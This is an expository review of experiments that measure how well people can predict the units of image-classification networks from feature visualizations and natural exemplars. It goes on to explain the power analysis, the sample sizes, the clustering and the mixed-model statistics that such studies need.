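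With natural exemplars, people scored about 80% for every model. Few differences between models were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no model's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's. The most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored lower than GoogLeNet. The models' ImageNet classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models did not have higher interpretability scores. With feature visualizations, interpretability scores tended to fall as classification accuracy rose.

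People did better with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations for all seven models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with both (the two vision transformers were not). The ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input came closest to an exception. Earlier research had suggested that such training makes feature visualizations cleaner, and people scored significantly higher with this model's visualizations than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but they still did much better with natural exemplars.

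With natural exemplars, participants' confident answers were correct more often than their unconfident ones for almost all models, but with feature visualizations this was true for at most two models. People who rely on feature visualizations may therefore have trouble telling when they have misunderstood a unit.

Training data may also have an effect that the averages don't show. In most models, a unit's depth in the network was barely related to how well people could predict it. But in the two models trained on 400 million images, units in later layers were clearly easier to predict than those in earlier layers. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training on very large datasets might make later layers more interpretable and earlier layers less so, which would leave the average about the same.

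The finding that scale did not help has some limits. In 2023 there was already a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as the largest model in the study, but its developers had not released it. The comparisons also don't isolate size. The larger models differed from GoogLeNet in design too, so a drawback of the newer designs could have cancelled out a benefit of size. Zimmermann and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed smaller ones. The study is still evidence against the hope that units become much easier to understand as a side effect of better performance.

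### Better feature visualizations

All of these experiments used the feature visualization method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, or an adaptation of it. That method may have scored poorly because of weaknesses that other synthetic images need not share. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, argue that it fails on newer networks because its images contain far more fine detail than photographs do, and they propose an alternative called MACO.

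MACO is based on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, r, which is its strength, and a phase, φ, which determines where its peaks fall. Previous methods adjusted both. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of the average activation of τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))).

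Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and τ is a random crop with added noise. Fixing r keeps the amount of fine detail at a natural level. Fel and colleagues adjusted the phases because earlier research had found that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

They tested the method on a version of the occlusion task with 191 people recruited through the website Prolific in September 2023. Each person saw either no references or a grid of four reference images made with the 2017 method, with MACO, or with MACO plus a mask that hides unimportant areas. Everyone completed 57 trials, covering 19 units in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

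Fel and colleagues first ran a pilot with 42 people, placing the patches as in the 2021 study. People without references scored 83%, because one patch often covered only background. To fix this, in the main study they kept the patch that lowered the activation most but placed the other on a different object or on a different part of the same object.

The final analysis excluded 17 people who had scored significantly below 50%. If all 191 participants had guessed, chance would have produced fewer than ten scores that low, so some of the 17 had probably misunderstood the question and chosen the wrong image on purpose.

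Fel and colleagues analysed the results as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The log-odds were higher with MACO than without references, by 0.92 without the mask and 0.69 with it. They were also higher with MACO than with the 2017 method, by 0.66 without the mask and 0.43 with it. All four differences were significant. Subtracting these figures puts the 2017 method 0.26 above the condition without references, a difference that was not significant.

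With effects of this size, someone who has a 60% chance of getting a trial right without references would have a chance of about 66% with the 2017 method, 75% with masked MACO images and 79% with unmasked ones. These percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that MACO was a substantial improvement. The mask brought no measurable benefit.

The study had no condition with natural exemplars, so it did not test whether MACO images are as helpful. Unlike the earlier experiments, it used units from each network's output layer, where every unit stands for a named class such as broccoli, peacock or computer mouse. Someone who recognizes broccoli in the references can choose the copy that shows more of it. Units inside a network have no such labels, and people may find MACO images of them much harder to use.

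Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on a misleading cue, an image that reveals the cue may have to look unlike any photograph.

### Single neurons and distributed features

The earlier experiments tested individual channels and output units. If networks use superposition, many of these units respond to several unrelated things, and no set of pictures will explain them well. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) used three experiments, with 15,720 responses from 560 participants, to compare single neurons with features spread over a whole layer.

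The researchers started with 80 neurons in ResNet-50, most of which came from the 2023 study. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of its entire layer. They arranged these in a table A, with one row per photograph, and used a method called non-negative matrix factorization to approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UW.

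Each row of W is a pattern of activity across the layer, and U gives the amount of each pattern in each photograph. Neither W nor U contains negative numbers, so patterns can't cancel each other out. The researchers chose the pattern that was most often the strongest in the neuron's 300 photographs. This pattern resembles an SAE feature but comes from a different method.

Participants then did the original task with natural exemplars, for either 40 neurons or 40 distributed features. The distributed features were significantly easier to predict, especially in the deepest layers. They also had a larger effect on the network's output score, which fell more when the researchers set a distributed feature's activation to zero than when they did the same to a single neuron.

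The second experiment was designed to stop participants from ruling out whichever query image resembles the minimally activating references. If those references all show monkeys, for example, a participant can reject a query image of a monkey. The researchers therefore chose minimally activating references with the same mix of ImageNet categories as the maximally activating ones. Where they couldn't find enough such images, they matched broader categories. The third experiment examined the effect of combining natural exemplars with feature visualizations.

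These results support the view that single neurons are often the wrong things to explain. However, the selection procedure may exaggerate the difference. The researchers began with a neuron's top photographs and picked the dominant pattern among them, which was likely to be coherent. They did not test the weaker patterns from the same photographs, which people might find harder to predict. The paper describes its measure as visual coherence, a proxy for interpretability. It also cites the 2023 study as showing that scale improves interpretability, but that study found no such improvement.

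### Predicting where a feature activates

The most recent of these studies, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), switches to SAE features and a different task. Participants see a feature visualization together with maps of the important regions, and must predict where in a new image the feature will activate. This is another way to distinguish people who understand that a feature responds to feathers from people who have only learned that it goes with birds. Someone in the second group may recognize the right photograph but won't know which part of the bird to point to.

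Colin and colleagues applied this task to SAE features from a range of vision transformers. Some of the models were trained with category labels, some were self-supervised (trained on images without labels), and some were foundation models (large models meant for many purposes). Features from the self-supervised and foundation models were consistently harder to predict than features from comparable models trained with labels. This fits the 2023 finding that larger training sets don't automatically make units easier to understand, though the units and the task were different.

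Colin and colleagues also investigated whether models that judge similarity as people do have more interpretable features. All the models agreed well with people about fine differences in appearance, so this agreement couldn't explain why some were more interpretable than others. How closely a model's broad groupings matched people's categories was a better predictor of interpretability. The researchers take this to mean that interpretability depends more on human-like categories than on human-like perception. But the evidence is a correlation, and training with labels could plausibly produce both the human-like categories and the more predictable features. A further experiment could test this by changing a model's categories while keeping its type of training the same.

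### Comparing scores across tasks

It is tempting to put all these percentages in one ranking, but they depend heavily on the task. The scores for GoogLeNet show this best, because the network and the two kinds of explanation stay the same while the task varies:

| Task | Natural exemplars | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first laboratory experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Two photographs, second laboratory experiment, nine references from each end | 91% | 72% |
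| Two photographs, second laboratory experiment, one reference | 73% | 64% |
| Two photographs, online | 84% | 65% |
| One photograph with different patches covered, online | 66–67% | 67% |

Scores for natural exemplars range from 66% to 92% here. The last two rows differ by about 17 points, even though they come from the same research group, which recruited workers on the same website. The difference is most likely due to the query images. Two photographs from opposite extremes usually have little in common, while two copies of one photograph differ only in their patches, and both may still activate the unit strongly. A score of 67% in the occlusion task is therefore no evidence that an explanation is worse than one that scored 82% with two photographs.

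Subtracting the score without references makes the results somewhat easier to compare, because it removes what people can work out from the query images alone. Natural exemplars added around 40 points in the first laboratory experiment, where people without references were close to chance, but only 6 or 7 points in the occlusion task. The difference between these gains still depends on how hard the query images were. Converting the scores to d′ doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the query images either, and gives about 2.0 for natural exemplars in the first experiment and 0.6 in the occlusion task.

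Tasks in which people point to a location are even harder to compare with the others, because the score expected from guessing need not be 50%. It depends on how many locations participants can choose from and how the researchers treat near misses.

Comparisons between conditions within one experiment avoid these problems, but researchers can't safely combine comparisons from different experiments to rank methods. The 2017 feature visualizations were less helpful than MACO images in one task and less helpful than natural exemplars in another. Researchers can't tell from these results whether MACO images or natural exemplars are more helpful. They would have to test both on the same units with the same query images.

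## How many units and responses does a comparison need?

In their 2023 comparison of nine models, Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 units per model and collected 30 valid responses per unit. They based these numbers on an a priori power analysis, which is a calculation done before data collection to find the sample size needed. Several inputs to this calculation are judgements that other researchers might make differently.

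### What the calculation requires

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people can predict the units of one network better than those of another. The researcher tests some units from each network and runs a significance test on the scores. The test may show a difference when there is none or fail to show one that exists.

The significance level, α, is the probability of finding a difference if the networks are actually equal. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size if it exists. *Argus* (Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues, 2020) gives the conventional values as 0.05 for α and 0.8 for power. With 80% power, a study will miss one in five real effects of the stated size. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, argues that the 80% convention has no solid basis and that researchers should weigh the cost of collecting more data against the benefit of making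 fewer errors.

Power depends on the size of the effect, so the researcher has to choose a size to plan for. Most planning software expresses it as Cohen's d, which here is the difference divided by the standard deviation of individual units' scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are easy to use but are a poor guide to whether an effect matters. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a medium effect is a difference of 7.5 points, but if the standard deviation is 10 points, it is a difference of 5.

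Researchers who test explanations still often rely on these labels. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), for instance, assumes a medium effect, an α of 0.05 and 80% power, and calculates a need for 53 participants in each of six conditions. The calculation is standard, but it doesn't justify assuming a medium effect.

Lakens recommends planning for the smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference that researchers would consider practically relevant. Researchers can choose this threshold without knowing the true effect. If they plan for 95% power at that threshold, they have at most a 5% chance of missing an effect at least that large, provided their other assumptions hold.

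### Where the 86 units come from

Zimmermann and colleagues ran a pilot with two of the models, GoogLeNet and the ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input. The average scores differed by 0.10 and the standard deviation was 0.15, which gives a Cohen's d of 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. The researchers also considered a difference of ten percentage points practically relevant, so 0.10 was also their smallest effect of interest.

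The researchers set α to 0.01 and power to 0.95, and the planning program G\*Power gave a minimum of 86 units per model. (The paper calls power a "β-level", although β normally stands for the probability of missing an effect.)

A simple formula gets close to this number. If the researcher tests n units from each model and their scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a two-sided test at α = 0.01, the observed difference must be at least 2.576 standard errors from zero. To pass this threshold 95% of the time, the true difference must be another 1.645 standard errors above it, because 95% of a normal distribution lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The true difference must therefore equal (2.576 + 1.645) × σ√(2/n). Dividing by σ and solving for n gives

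n = 2(2.576 + 1.645)²/d².

With d = 0.67, n is about 79. Three adjustments bring it to 86:

1. The unrounded value of d is 0.667, which raises n to 80.2.
2. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but the researcher has to estimate it from the data. Allowing for this, as a t-test does, adds about 1.7 units and gives 81.8. A t-test would therefore need 82 units per model.
3. Zimmermann and colleagues planned to use the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the units of both models together and compares the ranks. According to the *G*Power 3.1 manual* (2017), this test is 3/π, or 95.5%, as efficient as a t-test when the scores follow a normal distribution. Dividing 81.8 by 0.955 gives 85.7, which rounds up to 86.

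The figure of 86 units matches a calculation whose last adjustment assumes normally distributed scores, but Zimmermann and colleagues chose the Mann-Whitney test because they did not expect the scores to be normal. The test is still valid for other distributions, but its power depends on the distribution. The manual gives its lowest possible efficiency relative to a t-test as 86.4%, which would raise the requirement to 95 units. For some non-normal distributions the test is more efficient than a t-test, so the true requirement could also be lower than 86.

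The error rates had a larger effect on the sample size. With the conventional α of 0.05 and 80% power, about 38 units per model would have been enough to detect the same ten-point difference. Keeping α at 0.01, the researchers would have needed 57 units for 80% power, 72 for 90% and 86 for 95%. The last 14 units raised power by five percentage points, half as much as the 15 before them.

### Detecting smaller differences

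Since the formula divides by d², halving the difference that a study should detect roughly quadruples the number of units. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing several possible effect sizes before settling on a sample. The table does this for the 2023 study's α of 0.01 and standard deviation of 15 points:

| Difference between models | Cohen's d | Units per model for 95% power | Responses per model, at 30 per unit | Power with 84 units |
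|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1.00 | 40 | 1,200 | over 99% |
| 10 points | 0.67 | 86 | 2,580 | 95% |
| 6 points | 0.40 | 235 | 7,050 | 47% |
| 5 points | 0.33 | 338 | 10,140 | 31% |

With 84 units per model, the study would probably have missed a real five-point difference between two models. The researchers accepted this when they set their threshold at ten points, but they gave no reason for choosing that number. A five-point difference might matter to someone tracking gradual progress from one model to the next. Quadrupling every sample would have raised the study's cost from about 12,000 to about 48,000 US dollars.

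A researcher who compares two explanations can collect fewer responses by testing both on the same units. The number of units needed then depends on the standard deviation of the difference between each unit's two scores, which is smaller when units that are easy with one explanation also tend to be easy with the other. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 15 points each, about 46 units would be enough to detect a ten-point difference with the same α and power. But the researcher can't count on such a correlation. Zimmermann and colleagues found a moderate correlation between scores for natural exemplars and feature visualizations in only a few models.

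For studies that estimate a model's average score rather than test a difference, Lakens describes planning for precision, in which the researcher chooses how wide the confidence interval may be. The study then needs (1.96 × standard deviation/margin)² units. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a margin of 3 points on either side, that is 97 units. He adds that the literature offers little help in choosing the margin, and that people who ask for a certain precision often really want to distinguish one effect from another, which calls for a power analysis.

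### How many responses per unit

The calculation so far treats each unit's score as known exactly. In practice, the score is an average of right and wrong answers, and it would differ if other people answered.

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the probability that a response to this unit is right. The average value of a response is then p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

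p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent responses add up, so the number correct out of n responses has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the proportion correct and divides the variance by n². The proportion correct therefore has a variance of p(1 − p)/n and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the binomial noise in a unit's score.

Zimmermann and colleagues accepted a standard deviation of 0.1, or ten percentage points, and concluded that they needed 30 responses per unit. That criterion requires only 25 responses at p = 0.5, where the noise is greatest, and 16 at p = 0.8. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but 30 conveniently allowed for ten trials per unit with three responses each. With 30 responses, the standard deviation is 9.1 points at p = 0.5 and 7.3 points at p = 0.8.

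An individual unit's score is still very uncertain. If people answer correctly 24 times out of 30, the unit scores 80%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p, with the standard deviation calculated from p itself. It is more reliable for small samples than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed score, which would give 65.7% to 94.3% here and can produce limits above 100%.

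Noise also makes units look more different than they are. If people could predict each of a model's 84 tested units with exactly 80% accuracy, then after 30 responses per unit, the lowest score would probably be around 60% and the highest around 97%. A researcher who presented those two units as examples of bad and good interpretability would be showing a difference produced entirely by chance. Claims about particular units should therefore be checked by testing those units again with new responses.

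Distinguishing a unit's score from chance takes fewer responses than measuring it precisely. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a study in which people choose between two responses from an AI assistant. About 32 independent choices give 80% power to distinguish a true rate of 74% from the 50% expected by chance, at an α of 0.05. Thirty responses are nearly enough to show that people can predict a unit whose true score is around 74%, but too few to show whether that score is closer to 65% or 85%.

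### From responses to participants

Earlier experiments of this kind had given each person up to 24 trials. Longer sessions make better use of the time people spend on instructions and practice, but Zimmermann and colleagues worried that Mechanical Turk workers, who are used to short tasks, would lose focus and start guessing. They settled on 55 trials per person, of which 40 were real.

The number of participants follows from the total number of responses:

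- 86 units × 30 responses = 2,580 responses, which would take 64.5 participants with 40 trials each.
- 84 units × 30 responses = 2,520 responses, which takes exactly 63 participants.

They chose the second option. Each participant judged 40 different units out of the 84. Rounding down from 86 units to 84 reduced the planned power from 95% to about 94.5%. They could also have rounded up to 88 units and 66 participants. They had to recruit more than 63 people because some workers failed the quality checks.

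### More units or more responses

With 2,520 responses, a researcher could test 84 units with 30 responses each or 252 units with 10 each. Both options take 63 participants, and the better one depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

A model's average score is uncertain for two reasons. The researcher has tested only some of the units, and the responses to those units are noisy. If the true scores of individual units have a variance of σ², and the researcher tests U units with n responses each, the variance of the average is

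σ²/U + (average of p(1 − p))/(U × n).

The second term depends only on the total number of responses, so it is the same for both options. The first term shrinks as the number of units grows. If the true unit scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, then σ² is 0.0225 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.0225 = 0.1375.

| | 84 units, 30 responses each | 252 units, 10 responses each |
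|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the model's average | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Noise in one unit's score, if its true score is 80% | 7.3 points | 12.6 points |
| 95% Wilson interval for a unit that scores 80% | 62.7% to 90.5% | 49.0% to 94.3% |

Testing more units reduces the standard error of the model's average by a third. However, a unit that scores 80% on ten responses can't be reliably distinguished from one that people can only guess at, because its confidence interval includes 50%, the score expected from guessing. Testing more units is therefore better for comparing models, while collecting more responses per unit is better for judging individual units.

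Collecting more responses to the same units makes a model's average only slightly more precise. Even an unlimited number of responses to each of the 84 units would reduce the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.6 points, because the remaining error comes from not testing the model's other units.

The advantage of testing more units depends on how much the units differ. If their true scores had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the standard errors would be 0.96 points for 84 units and 0.85 for 252. All these figures also assume independent responses, but in practice the same people and images recur across trials.

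Preparing new units can also take a lot of computation. Finding natural exemplars for more units adds almost none, because a single pass through the dataset covers all units, but each additional unit needs its own feature visualizations. For most of their models, Zimmermann and colleagues needed 25 graphics processors for about 12 hours to visualize 100 units. At that rate, 252 units would take about 30 hours per model.

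Response noise also affects the estimate of 86 units, because it makes the measured scores vary more. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the number of units before the number of responses. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, scores based on 30 responses per unit will have a standard deviation of about 16.5 points. Detecting a ten-point difference with the same α and power would then take about 103 units per model, or 3,090 responses. With ten responses per unit, it would take about 137 units but only 1,370 responses. The 15 points in the pilot may already have included some noise, in which case 103 is too high.

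The same distinction arises in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which compares automated metrics with people's ratings of 25 or 30 explanations per dataset. Its power analysis counts explanations rather than participants, and finds 80% power only for correlations of 0.5 or more. More raters would make each explanation's average rating more precise, but wouldn't increase the number of explanations. The paper argues that a metric good enough to replace human judgement would show a large correlation, and that correlations below 0.3 would be of little practical use. This is reasonable for a first study, but the study could easily miss correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, at which a metric might still be useful.

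### How safe were the assumptions?

The participants in the 2023 pilot were the study's first authors and other members of their laboratory. Zimmermann and colleagues saw this as an advantage because they could be sure that everyone understood the task. But the main experiment used crowd workers, whose scores might have had a different average or spread. The 2021 study's first authors had done only slightly better than crowd workers, so using colleagues may not have distorted the pilot much. The choice of models could matter more, because the pilot covered only two of the nine and the standard deviation could be different in the other seven.

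Taking an effect size from a pilot is risky in general. Small samples give imprecise estimates. Researchers are also more likely to continue when the pilot shows a large effect, because the main study then looks feasible. Lakens calls this tendency follow-up bias. In an example from *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science*, a researcher relies on an earlier estimate of d = 1.34 when the true value is 0.5. The researcher concludes that ten participants per group will give 80% power, but the actual power is 19%.

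The ten-point difference in the 2023 study is less vulnerable to this problem because Zimmermann and colleagues independently judged ten points to be practically relevant. It would still be a sensible target if the true difference between the two pilot models were only four points. However, they took the standard deviation from the pilot alone. If the true standard deviation were 12 points, 56 units per model would be enough. If it were 20, the study would need 151 per model, and 84 would give about 71% power instead of 95%.

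A more cautious researcher could use safeguard power, which Lakens describes following Perugini and colleagues, and plan for the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the pilot's effect size. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many units their pilot included. If it had 20 per model, the lower end of the interval around a d of 0.67 would be about 0.39, and the main study would need around 240 units per model. This sample size is more conservative but not necessarily more accurate. A larger pilot with crowd workers, used only to estimate the standard deviation, would address the problem more directly.

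If a researcher runs many significance tests at an α of 0.05, some will probably be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing α by the number of tests. Lakens advises researchers to use the corrected α in the power analysis as well, since a stricter threshold requires a larger sample. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) does this for two tests, setting α to 0.025, and arrives at a minimum of 257 participants.

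Zimmermann and colleagues did the same for up to five tests, which gave them an α of 0.01. But nine models form 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs, and the seven models they also tested with feature visualizations form another 21. If all nine models were equally interpretable and the 36 tests were independent, testing each pair at 0.01 would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time. Each model appears in eight pairs, so the tests aren't independent and this figure is only approximate.

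A Bonferroni correction for 36 tests would reduce α to about 0.0014. With 84 units per model, the power to detect a ten-point difference between a given pair of models would fall from about 95% to 83%, and the power to detect a five-point difference would be only 13%. Restoring 95% power for the ten-point difference would take about 114 units per model.

For their final analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the planned Mann-Whitney test with a Conover test, which is also based on ranks, and the Bonferroni correction with a Holm correction. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. It was a sensible choice for 36 comparisons because it limits false positives as well as Bonferroni does and never detects fewer differences. Because of these changes, the original power analysis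 doesn't describe the tests they ran.

Planning fewer comparisons could have reduced the problem. Testing whether any model's units are easier to predict than GoogLeNet's takes only eight comparisons, one for each of the other models. With a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, about 93 units per model would give 95% power to detect a ten-point difference.

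## What changes when the same people and images recur across trials?

In their power calculation for the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues assumed 30 independent trials per unit. Two responses are independent if knowing whether one was right doesn't help predict whether the other was. But the 2,520 responses for each model came from only 63 people, who judged 84 units, with ten image sets per unit. An image set is the reference and query images shown in one trial. If the first person to see an image set answers correctly, the set is probably easy, so the next person is more likely to be right. The 2,520 responses therefore carry less information than 2,520 independent ones would.

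### The design effect

The design effect measures this loss. Suppose the responses fall into clusters, such as all responses to one image set. Let m be the number of responses per cluster and ρ the correlation between two responses from the same cluster. If each response has a variance of v, the sum of a cluster's m responses has a variance of

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first term is the variance that independent responses would give, so clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of responses by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would provide the same information.

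The 2023 study collected three responses to each image set, so m is 3. With an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, and the 30 responses to a unit give about as much information as 19 independent ones. For a unit that people predict with 80% accuracy, the noise in its score rises from 7.3 percentage points to 9.2. For a unit at 50%, it rises from 9.1 to 11.5, which is more than the 10 points that the researchers were willing to accept.

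The paper doesn't report ρ. A value of 0.1 would give an effective sample of 25, and a value of 0.5 would give 15. A rough check is possible using the 2021 occlusion experiment, where Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who saw the same images had an average agreement of at most 0.40. On their scale, two people who each have a probability p of being right on a trial have an expected agreement of (2p − 1)². At an average accuracy of 67%, an agreement of 0.40 would correspond to a ρ of about 0.3, part of which would come from differences between units. A ρ of 0.3 for image sets alone may therefore be a little high, though the task was different. Readers can estimate ρ for the 2023 task from the published responses.

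Recruiting more people for the same images helps less and less. With ten image sets and a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample cannot exceed 10/0.3, or about 33, however many people respond. Using more image sets works better. Zimmermann and colleagues prepared 20 per unit but kept half for a later experiment. Spreading the same 30 responses over all 20 would have raised the effective sample from 19 to 25.

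Responses are also clustered by person. Nobody in the 2023 study judged the same unit twice, so this doesn't affect a single unit's score, but each person contributed 40 responses to the model's average. Even a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 2.95, which makes 2,520 responses equivalent to about 850 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, this ρ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points in people's true accuracy, which is quite plausible for crowd workers.

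### Which population each sample represents

A study samples several things at once, and each sample supports a different generalization. In the 2023 study, these were:

- **Participants:** the workers represent other experienced crowd workers who would pass the same checks.
- **Units:** the 84 units represent the other units in the eligible layers of the same model.
- **Image sets:** the ten sets per unit represent other photographs from the extremes of that unit's activations on ImageNet.

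The researchers picked the nine models to cover particular differences in size, design and training. They didn't draw the models at random, so no calculation of sampling error can extend the results to vision models in general.

Other fields have the same problem. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe a social psychologist who shows people faces from two ethnic groups and wants conclusions that hold for other participants and other faces. Statisticians would treat participants and faces as random effects, meaning that those in the study are a sample from a larger population. A fixed effect is a factor whose tested values are the only ones of interest, such as explanation method in a comparison of two methods.

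Researchers often treat participants as a sample but the items they respond to as fixed. The psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticized this in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, whose title refers to experiments with words. In a later summary of his research, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, he extends the point to pictures and other items and says the resulting statistical claims are often "wildly exaggerated".

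Suppose natural exemplars and feature visualizations are equally helpful on average across all of a network's units, but the difference between them varies from unit to unit with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. In a random sample of 18 units, the average difference will have a standard deviation of 15/√18, or 3.5 points, from the choice of units alone. Suppose also that 50 people per condition judge all 18 units with about 70% accuracy, and the researcher treats only the people as a sample. A test at an α of 0.05 will find a significant difference about 31% of the time. With 500 people per condition, this rises to about 71%, because the additional people only give a more precise estimate of the chance difference between the methods on those 18 units.

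The significant result would be correct for the 18 units but wrong for the network. The 2021 experiment had this design, with 18 units, 50 people per condition and significance tests on the participants' scores. It found no significant difference between the four kinds of reference images, so it didn't make this error. Its finding that references raise accuracy by 6 or 7 points is less secure for GoogLeNet's other units than the tests suggest. However, the conditions gave similar scores for most units, so the differences between conditions probably varied less across units than in the example.

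Sampling few units also limits power. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments...*, analysed crossed designs, in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items. They found that as participants are added, power usually approaches a maximum below 100%, which can be low if there are few items. In the example above, if the true difference were ten points, a correct analysis would have at most about 76% power with 18 units and about 97% with 36, however many people took part.

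Treating items as fixed is sometimes reasonable. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* gives two cases, one where a single item can refute a claim that something is always true, and one where the items are practically identical, such as chocolate bars of one brand. A researcher who tests every unit in a layer can also treat the units as fixed when making claims about that layer. These exceptions don't cover a few dozen units from a large network, because units differ a great deal in how easily people can predict them.

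### Averaging over participants or over units

Borowski and colleagues based their error bars on the participants' averages. In their first experiment, everyone judged the same 45 units but saw different images. This partly follows Clark's proposal to give each person a different random sample of items so that a conventional analysis becomes correct. The error bars therefore account for variation across people and images, but not across units.

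The omission matters for their score of 82 ± 4% with feature visualizations. If the units' true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, testing only 45 units would contribute a standard error of 2.2 points. Together with the 2 points from the participants, this would give a total standard error of 3 points, so the estimate for the whole network would be 82 ± 6%. That would make the 72% that people scored on mostly different units in the second experiment less surprising.

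In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues instead averaged over units, reducing each unit's responses to one score and bootstrapping those scores. This accounts for the clustering within a unit, because noise from hard or easy image sets makes the unit scores vary more, which widens the interval. The design effect of 1.6 therefore weakens claims about single units but doesn't invalidate the intervals around the models' averages.

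Those intervals don't account for variation in which workers were sampled. Each worker judged almost half of a model's units, so an unusually able group would raise most of the unit scores together without widening the spread between them. If workers' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9 points, sampling 63 workers would add a standard error of about 1.1 points to the average. Combining this in quadrature with a standard error of 1.8 points gives 2.1 points. The intervals are probably slightly too narrow, but not by enough to change the conclusion that the models differ little.

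### A model with every source of variation

A mixed model includes fixed and random effects together, so it can account for people, units and image sets in one analysis. Since each response is either right or wrong, the usual choice is a logistic version, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + a + b + c.

Here p is the probability that a particular person answers a particular trial correctly. The condition, x, is 0 for feature visualizations and 1 for natural exemplars. The fixed effect β₁ is the advantage of natural exemplars, which the study is meant to estimate, and β₀ sets the level for feature visualizations. The other three terms are random effects:

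- a is how much better or worse this person is than average;
- b is how much easier or harder this unit is than average;
- c is how much easier or harder this image set is than others for the same unit.

The model assumes that a, b and c are each normally distributed with a mean of zero, and it estimates their standard deviations from the data. If β₀ is 0.85 and β₁ is 0.46, an average person has a 70% chance of being right on an average trial with feature visualizations and a 79% chance with natural exemplars. For a fairly able person (a = 0.3), a hard unit (b = −0.6) and an easy image set (c = 0.4), the log-odds with natural exemplars are 0.85 + 0.46 + 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.41, which corresponds to an 80% chance.

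The term b makes a unit equally easier or harder in both conditions, so it can't account for units that favour one explanation over the other, which caused the false positives in the earlier example. To allow for this, the researcher replaces β₁x with (β₁ + d)x, where d is another random effect that differs between units. Without d, a peculiarity of the tested units can still look like a general advantage. When the same people complete both conditions, the model also needs a similar term that differs between people.

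The formula also allows p to fall below 50%, the score expected from guessing. This is useful if some explanations mislead people. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues found one unit on which people scored clearly below chance.

### Finding power by simulation

No simple formula gives the power of such a model, because it depends on several standard deviations and on who sees which images. Researchers can estimate it by simulating the experiment:

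1. **Set the parameters.** Choose β₀, the smallest β₁ worth detecting and the standard deviations of the random effects. Fix the numbers of people, units and image sets, and decide who will see what.
2. **Generate data.** Draw a random value for every person, unit and image set, calculate p for each planned trial, and make the response correct with probability p.
3. **Fit the model.** Analyse the simulated responses exactly as planned for the real ones, and record whether β₁ is significant.
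4. **Repeat.** Do this many times, drawing new people, units and image sets each time.
5. **Count the detections.** If β₁ is significant in 800 of 1,000 simulated experiments, the estimated power is 80%.

With 1,000 repetitions, that estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With 100, the standard error would be 4 points, which is too large to tell 75% power from 80%.

The researcher can then double the number of people, units and image sets one at a time to see which raises power most. The simulation is also worth running with β₁ set to zero. If α is 0.05, about 5% of the simulated experiments should then give significant results. A much higher rate means that the planned analysis has left out a source of variation.

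The results are only as good as the assumed standard deviations, so researchers should try a range of values.

### The crowdsourced replication

Zimmermann and colleagues used this method to plan their online replication of the first laboratory experiment. With SIMR, a package for the statistics program R, they estimated the sample size needed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the laboratory one. They expected crowd workers' answers to be noisier, so they also chose cautious values for the variances and the average accuracy. The simulation gave a sample size of 130 people per condition, and the replication cost 447 US dollars, not counting pilots.

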